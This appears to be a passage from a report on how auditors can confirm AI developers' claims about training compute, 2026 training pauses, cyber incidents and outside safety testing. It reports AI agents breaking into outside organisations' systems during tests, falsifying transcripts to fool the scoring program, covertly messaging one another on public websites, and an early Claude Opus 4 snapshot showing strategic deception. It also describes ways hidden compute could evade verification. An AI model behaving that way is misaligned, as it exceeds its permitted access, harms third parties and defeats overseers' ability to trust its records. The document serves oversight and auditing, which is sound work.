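The confirmed hours are compatible with compute totals on either side of the threshold, so they cannot prove the developer's claim. The auditor also needs evidence that average utilisation was under about 65%. That is likely for an ordinary run, since Heim and colleagues assume only 34% in one of their examples, but an auditor who relied on what is typical would have no evidence about this run.

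The last column matters because the H100's rated speed roughly doubles in 8-bit arithmetic, which some developers use for part of their training. If a run were done entirely in 8-bit, the critical utilisation would fall to about 33%, and the claim would look much more doubtful. The auditor therefore has to find out which number format the run used, and the provider probably doesn't know.

Published rules of thumb also depend on the assumed chip speed. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10²⁶ operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the 16-bit speed used here, the formula gives about 38,000. They don't state the chip speed they used, but their estimate implies about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. An auditor who reports a FLOP figure should give the assumed speed and number format next to it.

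The provider may be able to supply some evidence of utilisation, because AI chips contain counters that track the instructions they execute. However, common monitoring tools report utilisation as the share of time a chip was busy with anything at all, which can be close to 100% while the chip does arithmetic at 40% of its peak rate. The auditor should therefore ask for the operations per second the chips achieved, or at least for the provider's definition of "utilisation".

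The developer's records provide a cross-check. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. If the developer says it trained a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would imply 39% utilisation in the example. The parameter and token counts still come from the developer, but they now have to be consistent with a number of hours that came from someone else.

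For smaller runs, accelerator-hours alone may be enough to show that a run stayed below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform at most about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour in 16-bit arithmetic, so reaching the threshold takes at least 28 million accelerator-hours, or 14 million in 8-bit arithmetic. The paused run in the model letter used 4.9 million, so it could not have crossed the threshold on that cluster at any utilisation. This calculation is worth doing before asking anyone for performance data.

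This reasoning gives only an upper limit on the compute used. If a developer claims to have used *at least* a certain amount, the provider's hours show that the chips were available to it but not that it used that much compute.

### Several clouds and the developer's own sites

Suppose the developer in the example had rented 20,000 chips from each of three providers, for 30 days each, and moved the half-trained model from one to the next. Each provider would truthfully confirm 14.4 million accelerator-hours, enough for at most 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. The three together allow for 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but someone who saw only one reply might conclude that the run stayed well below 10²⁶.

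Heim and colleagues foresaw this kind of evasion and recommend that providers estimate the rate of computing as well as the total. An auditor can similarly ask for the largest number of chips the developer held at one time. A provider that answers "20,000, for 30 days" has described a cluster big enough to cross the threshold if the work continued elsewhere, so the auditor knows to look for other providers. The auditor can also ask how much data moved into and out of the cluster. Providers meter this traffic, and it may indicate that machines elsewhere took part.

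If a developer also owns data centres, replies from every cloud provider would still leave part of its compute unconfirmed, because its usage records for those data centres are internal evidence. Google also designs many of its own AI chips. The outside companies most closely involved in a run on those chips in a Google data centre may be the chip manufacturer and the electricity supplier, and neither would know much about it.

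Delivery records can put an upper limit on how much computing a developer's own sites could have done, but the limit may be too loose to help. Suppose a supplier confirms that it delivered 50,000 H100s to a developer before January. Those chips could provide 438 million accelerator-hours over the year. The developer declares 300 million and says the chips were otherwise idle or under repair. Delivery records alone cannot show whether that is true, and at 40% utilisation the remaining 138 million hours would be enough for an undeclared run of almost 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

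### Checking declared uses and ruling out undeclared ones

Researchers who study how countries could verify AI treaties face the same problem on a larger scale. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the work into checking declared uses of compute and making sure there are no undeclared ones, and they split each task in two. The last column of the table below applies their scheme to confirmation requests, which the paper does not discuss.

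| What has to be verified | Example of a claim | What a confirmation request could add |
|---|---|---|
| The declared use really happened | "This cluster trained this model from January to March." | A provider can confirm the chips and dates, but not the model. |
| The declared use had the required properties | "The model passed the required risk test." | A testing laboratory can confirm its own result. |
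| Known data centres had no undeclared use | "These jobs account for all our use of the cluster." | A provider can supply a total to compare with the declared jobs. |
| No undeclared data centres exist | "We have no other large cluster." | No single party can confirm this. |

For undeclared compute, a letter to a cloud provider helps most with the third row. If the provider reports 43.2 million accelerator-hours and the developer's declared jobs add up to 41 million, then 2.2 million hours are unexplained. Running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips could have performed at most 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The auditor doesn't know what the chips did, but a hidden run in those hours could not have used more compute than this.

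For undeclared data centres, Baker and colleagues suggest tracing chips from owner to owner, inspecting sites, gathering information from data-centre suppliers and studying satellite images. They treat several of these methods as supplements because the methods are less robust. Their main proposal is six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

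Whistleblower programmes and interviews need relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect the layers that depend on chips or attached devices to remain vulnerable to circumvention until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Their report is a July 2025 working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, so the assessment is provisional.

Harack, Trager and colleagues are similarly cautious about the present in *Verification for International AI Governance*, published the same month. They judge that countries could not yet verify rules on data-centre computations, but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, including that developers will be able to spread training over many smaller sites with little loss of efficiency. In that case an auditor could not safely ignore small data centres.

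Both papers assume an opponent with the resources of a state. A company has fewer ways than a state to hide a large cluster from its lenders, suppliers and staff, so ordinary letters and interviews may work better in an audit than under a treaty. This is an inference, and nobody appears to have measured how often such methods would find a hidden cluster.

### How far hardware attestation has got

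Hardware attestation could give an auditor evidence about the content of a job that a cloud provider does not have. It lets a chip issue a signed report on the software it has loaded. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains the method, which relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected areas used in confidential computing. In simplified form it has four steps:

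1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into the chip.
2. When the protected area starts, the hardware computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the software it loads.
3. The auditor sends a fresh random number, and the hardware signs a report containing that number and the fingerprint. The number stops the developer from reusing an old report.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of software the auditor has already reviewed.

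The report may pass through the developer's computers on its way to the auditor, but the developer cannot change it without invalidating the signature. That gives the auditor some of the protection of a direct reply from an outside party.

Commercial use of trusted execution environments (TEEs) is growing. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the smaller company Tinfoil have published designs that use TEEs to convince customers that the operator cannot read what they send to an AI model. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential computing mode with its own attestation. Use in AI governance is much less advanced. Researchers have demonstrated verification methods with a small model inside a protected area of an ordinary processor, but Gloria Z says the methods still need testing on frontier models and in commercial operation. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that auditing a training run this way was less well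 explored than auditing a finished model.

The most important gap for compute claims is that an attestation covers one deployment, not whatever else the machine is doing. The operator could show the auditor a compliant program and secretly run another beside it. Gloria Z estimates roughly that in a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, a hidden 1% of the capacity would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 100 days. That is a strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Reaching 10²⁶ at the same rate would take more than 30 years, so hidden computing that would ruin the treaty might not matter to an auditor checking the higher threshold.

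The method also depends on trusting the manufacturer, because anyone who controls its signing keys could in principle produce a valid report for software that never ran. A settings file or start-up option that the designers forgot to include in the fingerprint can change what the software does while the fingerprint stays the same. The security firm Trail of Bits stressed this weakness in its audit of WhatsApp's design. A developer that owns the chips also has physical access to them, which makes some attacks easier.

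An auditor could combine attestation with confirmation. The provider's reply would give the total hours for the cluster, and the attestations would help identify which jobs used them. Auditors cannot yet rely on this for a whole frontier training run.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". By May 2024 the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it.

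Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported that OpenAI never kept the promise. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that it received far less than 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. In April 2026, Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker report that the team had received only around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

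Microsoft, OpenAI's cloud provider at the time, could have confirmed part of this. It would have known how much capacity OpenAI had under contract in July 2023, the total from which the 20% is calculated. It would not necessarily have known how much of that capacity the Superalignment team used. Kahn describes a budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter and extra requests that its executives turned down. Microsoft's records would show these internal decisions only if OpenAI had given the team a separate account or cluster.

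The promise was also too vague to check. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 million accelerator-hours a year, and the team used 2 million in its first year. The team was due 20 million on the first reading and 5 million on the second, so OpenAI would have broken its promise on either, but it would have been on schedule on the third. The four years do not end until July 2027, although the third reading became hard to believe once OpenAI disbanded the team.

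The age of the chips matters as well. Nvidia's A100 has a little under a third of the peak speed of its successor, the H100, in 16-bit arithmetic. If the team had received 2% of the accelerator-hours on A100s while everyone else used H100s, its share of the arithmetic would have been about 0.6%. The reports do not specify which chips the team used, but an auditor checking a promise like this would need to know whether to count hours or operations.

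Kahn's evidence is testimony from people close to the team. It is fairly strong, because several of them agreed and the team's former co-leader, Jan Leike, complained publicly about struggling for compute. But Kahn cites no figures from Microsoft or any other provider, so the testimony is not outside confirmation in the auditor's sense. A developer that wants such a promise to be checkable should state the total in accelerator-hours, give an amount for each year, and run the work in an account whose use the provider can report separately.

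### The training pauses of August and September 2026

The pauses OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 were harder to confirm than the invented pause in the model letter, because the companies mostly stopped particular kinds of work and did not promise to leave a cluster idle.

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it based on its scores. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

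In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which a model trains) for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

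The large run on hold would have been the easiest to check. If OpenAI had reserved a separate cluster for it, the provider could have confirmed that no machines were running there before 28 August. But if it planned to use chips already doing other work, the provider would have seen no change when the run started.

A provider could have said much less about the two-week pause. OpenAI could have kept its word and moved the chips to other training or to serving customers, leaving its accelerator-hours unchanged. Traffic patterns might not have revealed the pause either. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably recognise large-scale initial training and the serving of finished models, but reinforcement learning mixes the two, because the model has to produce many attempts before the developer can adjust it.

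Anthropic's pause was narrower still. A provider that cannot see code or data cannot tell which simulated tasks a model is training on, so it could have confirmed almost nothing about the riskier tasks. An auditor would need Anthropic's job logs and interviews with the staff who run the training.

The September pause covered more work, so it might have visibly reduced compute use, especially if OpenAI left the chips idle. But "tool-use" describes what a model is allowed to do, such as browsing the web or running programs, and a bill for accelerator-hours would not list that separately from ordinary chat. A sharp fall in hours would have supported OpenAI's statement, but steady hours would not have shown whether the pause happened.

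The public accounts of all these pauses rely on the companies' own statements, and it is unclear from them whether a cloud provider or any other outsider checked those statements. For one part of Anthropic's announcement, the best people to ask are the organisations running the external cyber evaluations, rather than cloud providers, because those organisations would know whether and when their work stopped.

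## Confirming claims about incidents

The organisations that run external cyber evaluations are also possible witnesses when a test goes wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each said that AI agents in their tests had broken into outside organisations' computers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task by itself, such as by running programs and visiting websites. These claims ought to be easier to confirm than claims about compute, because every break-in has a victim other than the developer. But the victim may not have noticed, and the testing organisation may have helped cause the accident.

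### Who can confirm an incident

The table is an inference from the records each party would normally keep.

| Party | What it can usually confirm | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Affected organisation | That someone entered its systems, when, and what data they reached | That the intruder was an AI agent, and whose |
| Testing partner | Which model ran in which test, and what network access it had | What happened on the victim's side |
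| Software host | When a file, page or account appeared and disappeared | Who was behind the account, and what a file did after someone downloaded it |
| Public authority | Whether and when the developer reported an incident to it | Whether the developer reported everything |

The affected organisation is usually the best party to ask whether an intrusion took place, but a request that gives no details of the claimed incident may not work. An organisation that has noticed nothing needs dates and network addresses from the developer before it can search its logs. The auditor can pass these on and still leave the organisation to fill in how many machines the intruder reached and what data it took. As in the model letter to the cloud provider, the auditor should also ask which records the answer comes from.

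A public authority that has received a developer's report can confirm what the developer told it. This helps catch a company that gives regulators one number and the public another, but it doesn't independently verify the number. An authority has its own evidence only if it has investigated the incident, run the test or been the victim.

### Who noticed first

The order in which people learned of an incident affects how much their confirmation is worth, and that order differed a good deal in three of the 2026 cases.

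| Incident | Who found it first | How the other side learned of it | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents after the victim's announcement | Hugging Face, for the intrusion and its dates |
| Anthropic's three organisations | The developer | Anthropic notified them | The organisations, if their logs still cover the period |
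| Australian Medicare portal | Apparently the developer | OpenAI informed the government | The government bodies that run the systems |

Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data sets, disclosed a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face had therefore described the breach before it could know what OpenAI would say. The two sides' records also agree on when the attack ended. Hugging Face reports that it cut the intruders off on 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found the same date in the agents' transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did. The transcripts also showed that about 700 agents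 took part, and Hugging Face probably could not have counted them from its own side.

California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, counts four Australian government bodies among those OpenAI had notified by 26 September. An agency whose website was allegedly accessed can check its own logs and establish whether the data concerned identifiable patients. It has no obvious reason to protect OpenAI, but it might prefer to play down a weakness in its own security, so an auditor should ask for the log entries as well as a statement.

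### Anthropic's three organisations

The Anthropic case is the closest of the three to an ordinary confirmation problem, because the developer found the incidents and then had to look for the victims. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own cyber evaluations. It began the review on 23 July and stopped all such evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, in which models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. It notified all three on 27 July, along with Irregular, which had built the test environments, and published its account on 30 July.

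The three incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 evaluation runs that Anthropic reviewed. In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of what the company calls a misunderstanding with Irregular.

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations. Neither had detected the activity. It was still trying to contact the third when it published.

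In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic says that it has notified all affected parties. This probably means that a message reached the third organisation, but the public accounts don't make clear whether it ever replied. If an auditor had written to all three and heard from two, the third would count as a non-response. Its silence could easily have an innocent explanation. Irregular has described one of the sites the models attacked as little known and lacking common security practices, and an organisation like that may have nobody who reads security mail. How far the silence should shift the auditor's view depends on how often an auditor would get no reply when checking a truthful developer's claims.

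The two organisations that did respond are weaker witnesses than Hugging Face. They learned of the intrusions from Anthropic, which also reported what they said. Anthropic has not published their names, so nobody else can write to them. An auditor would have to get the names and addresses from Anthropic in confidence and then check independently that the contacts are real.

Such letters would still be worth sending, because the affected organisations can check the extent of the damage. In July Anthropic said that in the most serious incident the model had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its later assessment says the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July post does not mention deletion. The owner of the database could have compared it with a backup and told an auditor in July that records were missing.

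In another of the incidents, a model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security checks removed it. PyPI's operators were better placed than the victim to act as witnesses, because they could confirm the times of upload and removal from their own records. They might also help an auditor assess the wording of Anthropic's claim, which counts one affected organisation, a security company whose infrastructure the model went on to enter. The other 14 systems may have had other owners, and a broader definition of "affected" would include them.

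None of these parties can confirm why a model acted as it did. Anthropic first said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew part of this, saying it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model had written.

### Irregular as a confirming party

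Irregular would be an obvious recipient for a confirmation request about these incidents, since it built the environments and presumably holds their network logs. But an auditor should treat its answers with care.

Irregular did publish its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It admits that the invented name of a target in one test matched a real domain, which it attributes to human oversight, and that internet access was unintentionally available. It says it has fixed the problem and is continuing its audit. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, found that the post contained nothing that earlier disclosures had not, and gave no total number of incidents. Irregular had previously declined to say whether there were any incidents beyond those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had announced.

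A party that may be at fault has reasons to describe an accident as small, rare and finished. Irregular also depends commercially on the companies whose claims it would be confirming. According to ComplexDiscovery, its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and in September 2025 Irregular raised $80 million at a reported valuation of $450 million. These interests can conflict, because blaming a client might protect Irregular's reputation for careful work but lose it a contract.

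Irregular says it waited to publish its post until all the customers concerned had commented publicly, out of respect for their processes. This may well have been a reasonable courtesy, but it makes the account less independent as evidence, because Irregular wrote it knowing what the customers had said. An auditor would do better to get Irregular's answers before the developer publishes.

An admission that hurts the company making it is more credible than a reassurance, so an auditor could give a good deal of weight to Irregular's statement that its own engineers picked the name. Irregular's reassurances need support. For example, it says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, are compatible with that, but Irregular does not say how many advanced simulations it ran. If it ran 500,000, its statement would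 allow for almost 50 incidents.

Irregular also says that the incident it discusses shows nothing particularly notable about any specific model's behaviour. This view suits its clients, but one of them, Anthropic, has since contradicted it. In its later assessment, Anthropic calls the behaviour of its model Claude Opus 4.7 in the name-matching test reckless, because the model recognised that the company was real and attacked it anyway.

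The accounts differ on the instructions too. Irregular says that the model received the internal addresses where it should find its target. Anthropic says that nothing in the prompt limited where the model could look. Both may be true, but the first account suggests that the model strayed, and the second that the test was badly written. The auditor can settle this by reading the prompt, and should generally ask Irregular for prompts, network logs and configuration files rather than its explanation of events.

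A shared testing partner can still reveal something that a single developer would miss. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that Irregular told it on 29 July about an incident involving OpenAI's models. Anthropic had notified Irregular two days earlier. The dates suggest that Anthropic's review led to OpenAI's discovery, although neither company says so.

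The same OpenAI post describes a second case, in which the tester was a public body, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, stopped the tests and told OpenAI on 3 August. It had found 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted targets, two of them involving an OpenAI model. AISI was partly responsible, because it had deliberately switched on internet access without telling the agents how they could use it. But it published its own account, which included this possible cause. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI also admitted it was not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. AISI's count and stated uncertainty are more useful to an auditor than Irregular's rate, which was given without a total.

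### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI let outsiders read its records in the Hugging Face case, which went further than answering letters. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The agreement of 29 July allowed the team to answer seven questions about the attack, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI set the period covered as 26 June to 13 July. METR took no payment, but the team accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

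The original plan was for two days. OpenAI invited the team back twice after the team had questioned the data and recorded gaps in it in draft reports. On the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of intrusion. By the end, the team had about 1,300. An auditor might conclude that it helps to put gaps in writing early, while the company can still fill them.

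| Evidence | What the investigators had | What was missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the agents left for one another | More than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board | The agents also used other channels, and may have been able to alter entries before OpenAI copied them |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, including the models' written reasoning | Slightly under 10% of the relevant activity; at least 96 transcripts contained falsified actions |
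| OpenAI's staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers | An assessment of OpenAI's own investigation was out of scope |
| The main model in the attack | No access | OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either |

The team also tested whether the set of transcripts was complete. It picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Wijk and colleagues estimate from the results that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. The method is sound because the sample comes from a different record than the transcripts. However, OpenAI supplied both records, so the test would not reveal a gap common to both.

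The falsified records are a more unusual problem. Some agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found clear signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they saw were small trials and easy to spot, and judging by their reasoning, the agents were trying to fool the program that scored the test, not human readers. But the investigators could not rule out better-hidden changes, so a developer could hand over its records honestly and still mislead an auditor. Outside evidence such as Hugging Face's logs offers some protection, although intruders may be able to alter a victim's logs too.

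Because there was so much text, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on that model. The investigators report that it made errors they did not catch for some time and often adopted the attacking agents' point of view uncritically. They also say they might not have noticed if it had misled them on purpose.

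OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. In return, the report includes a summary statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions, except where noted. One noted exception concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty, down from over a hundred in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest.

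The redaction statement is itself a kind of confirmation, because the investigators could compare the private and public versions and readers cannot. But the investigators vouch for the difference between the versions only as it bears on their own conclusions on seven questions. Readers cannot tell from the statement whether something important lay outside those questions.

Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, since it left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure and the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Some argued that nobody would call the report independent in another industry, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse to invite the same people back. Others replied that OpenAI had twice extended the visit and that a limited outside report was much better than none.

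The investigators largely concede the point about incentives. They write that METR's work depends on good relations with the companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it also means that their findings of fact are more trustworthy than their choice of emphasis. They also had only six days, far less than embedded assessors would have.

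Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. For an auditor, this may be the most important limit, though it attracted less attention than others. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI's spokesperson has since cited the independent report among the company's efforts to be transparent. The two reports may well agree, but the independent report is not confirmation of OpenAI's.

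### Estimating how many incidents are missing

The Hugging Face investigators could be fairly sure they had most of the evidence on one attack. It is much harder to know whether a developer has listed all its attacks, as Anthropic soon found.

In August, while assembling transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic noticed that its first search had missed a set of runs with internet access. Those runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which its model Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Preparing evidence for an outsider showed Anthropic that its list was incomplete, but there is no sign that it had hidden the fourth incident.

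If someone outside the company has made a list too, the auditor can estimate how many incidents are on neither. Ecologists use the same method to count animals: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked animals turn up in the next. Suppose a developer lists 40 incidents, outside researchers list 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The two lists together contain 40 + 15 − 10 = 45 different incidents. The developer has found 10 of the outsiders' 15, or two-thirds. If it has found two-thirds of all incidents, then its 40 are two-thirds of the total:

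> estimated total = 40 × 15 ÷ 10 = 60

About 15 incidents would then be missing from both lists. With so few matches, chance alone leaves a wide margin of error, from the 45 incidents already known to about 75. The estimate is also sensitive to matching errors. If the auditor wrongly treats two pairs of different incidents as the same, the true overlap is 8 and the correct estimate is 75.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. This will often be false, because conspicuous incidents, such as one that takes a website offline, are easier for everybody to find. The following invented case produces the same lists as before, although the true total is 90.

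| Type of incident | True number | On the developer's list | On the outsiders' list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 30 | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Quiet | 60 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 90 | 40 | 15 | 10 |

The auditor would again estimate 60 and miss a third of the incidents. The developer knows about every conspicuous incident but only one in six of the quiet ones. Because the outsiders' list leans towards conspicuous incidents, the auditor would overestimate the developer's coverage.

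Copying has the same effect. If the developer reads the outsiders' list and adds the five incidents missing from its own, the overlap becomes 15 and the estimate falls to 45 × 15 ÷ 15 = 45, which wrongly implies that the developer's list is now complete. The auditor should therefore obtain a dated copy of the developer's list before the outsiders publish theirs.

Dependence can also push the estimate up. A developer may search mainly its test logs while outsiders search mainly public websites, so each finds what the other tends to miss. With an overlap of only 5, the formula gives 120, even if the true total is still 60.

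Anthropic's second search shows that a second list from the same source can add little evidence. The wider search found all four known incidents, so the formula gives 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4, which suggests that none is missing. But both lists depend on Anthropic's transcripts, and AI models did much of the searching. One new type of automated monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Two searches that shared such a weakness would miss the same incidents.

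### Outside lists of OpenAI's incidents

In September 2026, researchers found that OpenAI's agents had used obscure websites to leave messages for one another. Because the agents left traces on public sites, outsiders could compile lists of them. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reported at least 12 sites beyond those already known, while *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (Reuters, 2026) reported at least 10.

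StartupCafe's *Agenţii marca OpenAI ar fi folosit cel puţin alte 10 site-uri*, a Romanian account of the Reuters story, says that Reuters examined the results of six researchers or groups. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an American organisation, found 18 previously undisclosed sites, and a group led by Sydney Von Arx found credible signs of agents on 23. They looked for identical strings of text, repeated user names and activity about the same research questions. Some of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI and many other customers use. The behaviour was closer to spam than to hacking. Reuters could not verify every case.

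An auditor could not use these figures in the formula, which divides by the overlap between two lists. The researchers were counting sites that nobody had disclosed before, so none of them was on OpenAI's public list and the overlap would be zero. An auditor could in principle compare Yoon's list with Von Arx's, but if the two searched in similar ways, they would miss the same sites.

The lists are more useful for finding people to write to. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. He holds the server logs and has no stake in OpenAI's reputation, but an auditor who asked OpenAI for a list of affected parties in early September might never have heard of him. An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal list could also check whether it includes each of the sites the researchers listed, which would test its completeness directly, even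 without an estimate of the total.

OpenAI continued its review, and by 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) attributes that figure to the company. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026), OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and still regarded the Hugging Face attack as the most serious case. It had warned that the review could take months.

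### California's allegation of 80 incidents

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related events. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The state says this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

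| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 18 and 23 | Websites with previously undisclosed agent activity | Two outside groups; Reuters could not verify each case |
| More than 100 | Organisations notified by 26 September | OpenAI's public statement |
| More than 80 | Losses of control during testing | California's allegation about what OpenAI told the attorney general |

The figures count different things, so they neither confirm nor contradict each other. One loss of control might affect ten organisations or none, and OpenAI may have notified some organisations about activity that it would not call a loss of control. The fact that 100 is larger than 80 therefore does not show that OpenAI has told the public about more incidents than it admitted to the state.

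Sources also describe the 80 incidents differently. The attorney general's office calls the Hugging Face attack one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", which sounds like 80 attacks on other people's computers, though some may never have left OpenAI's own network. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

If the allegation is accurate, the number came from OpenAI, and a company has little reason to exaggerate its failures to a law-enforcement body. But the attorney general could confirm only that OpenAI gave this number. He says he lacks the details because OpenAI has not answered his office's questions about the incidents and has responded to its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted letters. He is also suing the company, which gives him an interest in making its answers look poor. OpenAI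 disputes his account and told the Associated Press that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the activity and had engaged constructively with the attorney general.

An auditor with OpenAI's consent could make progress without waiting for the court. The auditor would first obtain the list behind the number, with a date and a definition for each entry, and match it against the notices to the 100 organisations. The auditor could then ask a sample of those organisations what they find in their own logs. Any entry that affected an outsider but has no matching notice should take priority, since the organisation concerned may still not know that anything happened.

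## Confirming claims about safety testing

When a developer says that outside experts tested a model, those experts are the only outsiders who know what happened, and most of them worked on the developer's terms. By contrast, an organisation that an AI agent has broken into can search its own logs. An auditor should ask the experts about each fact separately, because "tested" can mean anything from three days of queries to four months inside the company.

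### Six facts behind one claim

| Fact | Question for the evaluator | How a true answer can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Which model and checkpoint did you test, and with which safeguards on? | The developer may have changed the model before release. |
| Dates | When did you start and finish? | The developer may have settled on a release before the results arrived. |
| Length | How many working days did you have? | A two-week window may include days spent waiting for access. |
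| Access | Could you read the model's reasoning and the developer's internal records? | The access may have come too late to be useful. |
| Findings | What did you conclude, and what could you not assess? | "No evidence of a problem" may only mean that the tests were weak. |
| Summary | Is the developer's published summary of your work fair? | The evaluator may need the developer's permission to object. |

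Evaluators often get an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at one stage of its training) than customers do. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developer did not intend, and *A Science of Scheming* lists 16 sets of its tests. In May 2025 Apollo reported that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 engaged in more strategic deception than any other frontier model it had studied. That finding applies to the snapshot, so an auditor would have to ask Anthropic what it changed before release, and ask Apollo whether it tested the released model.

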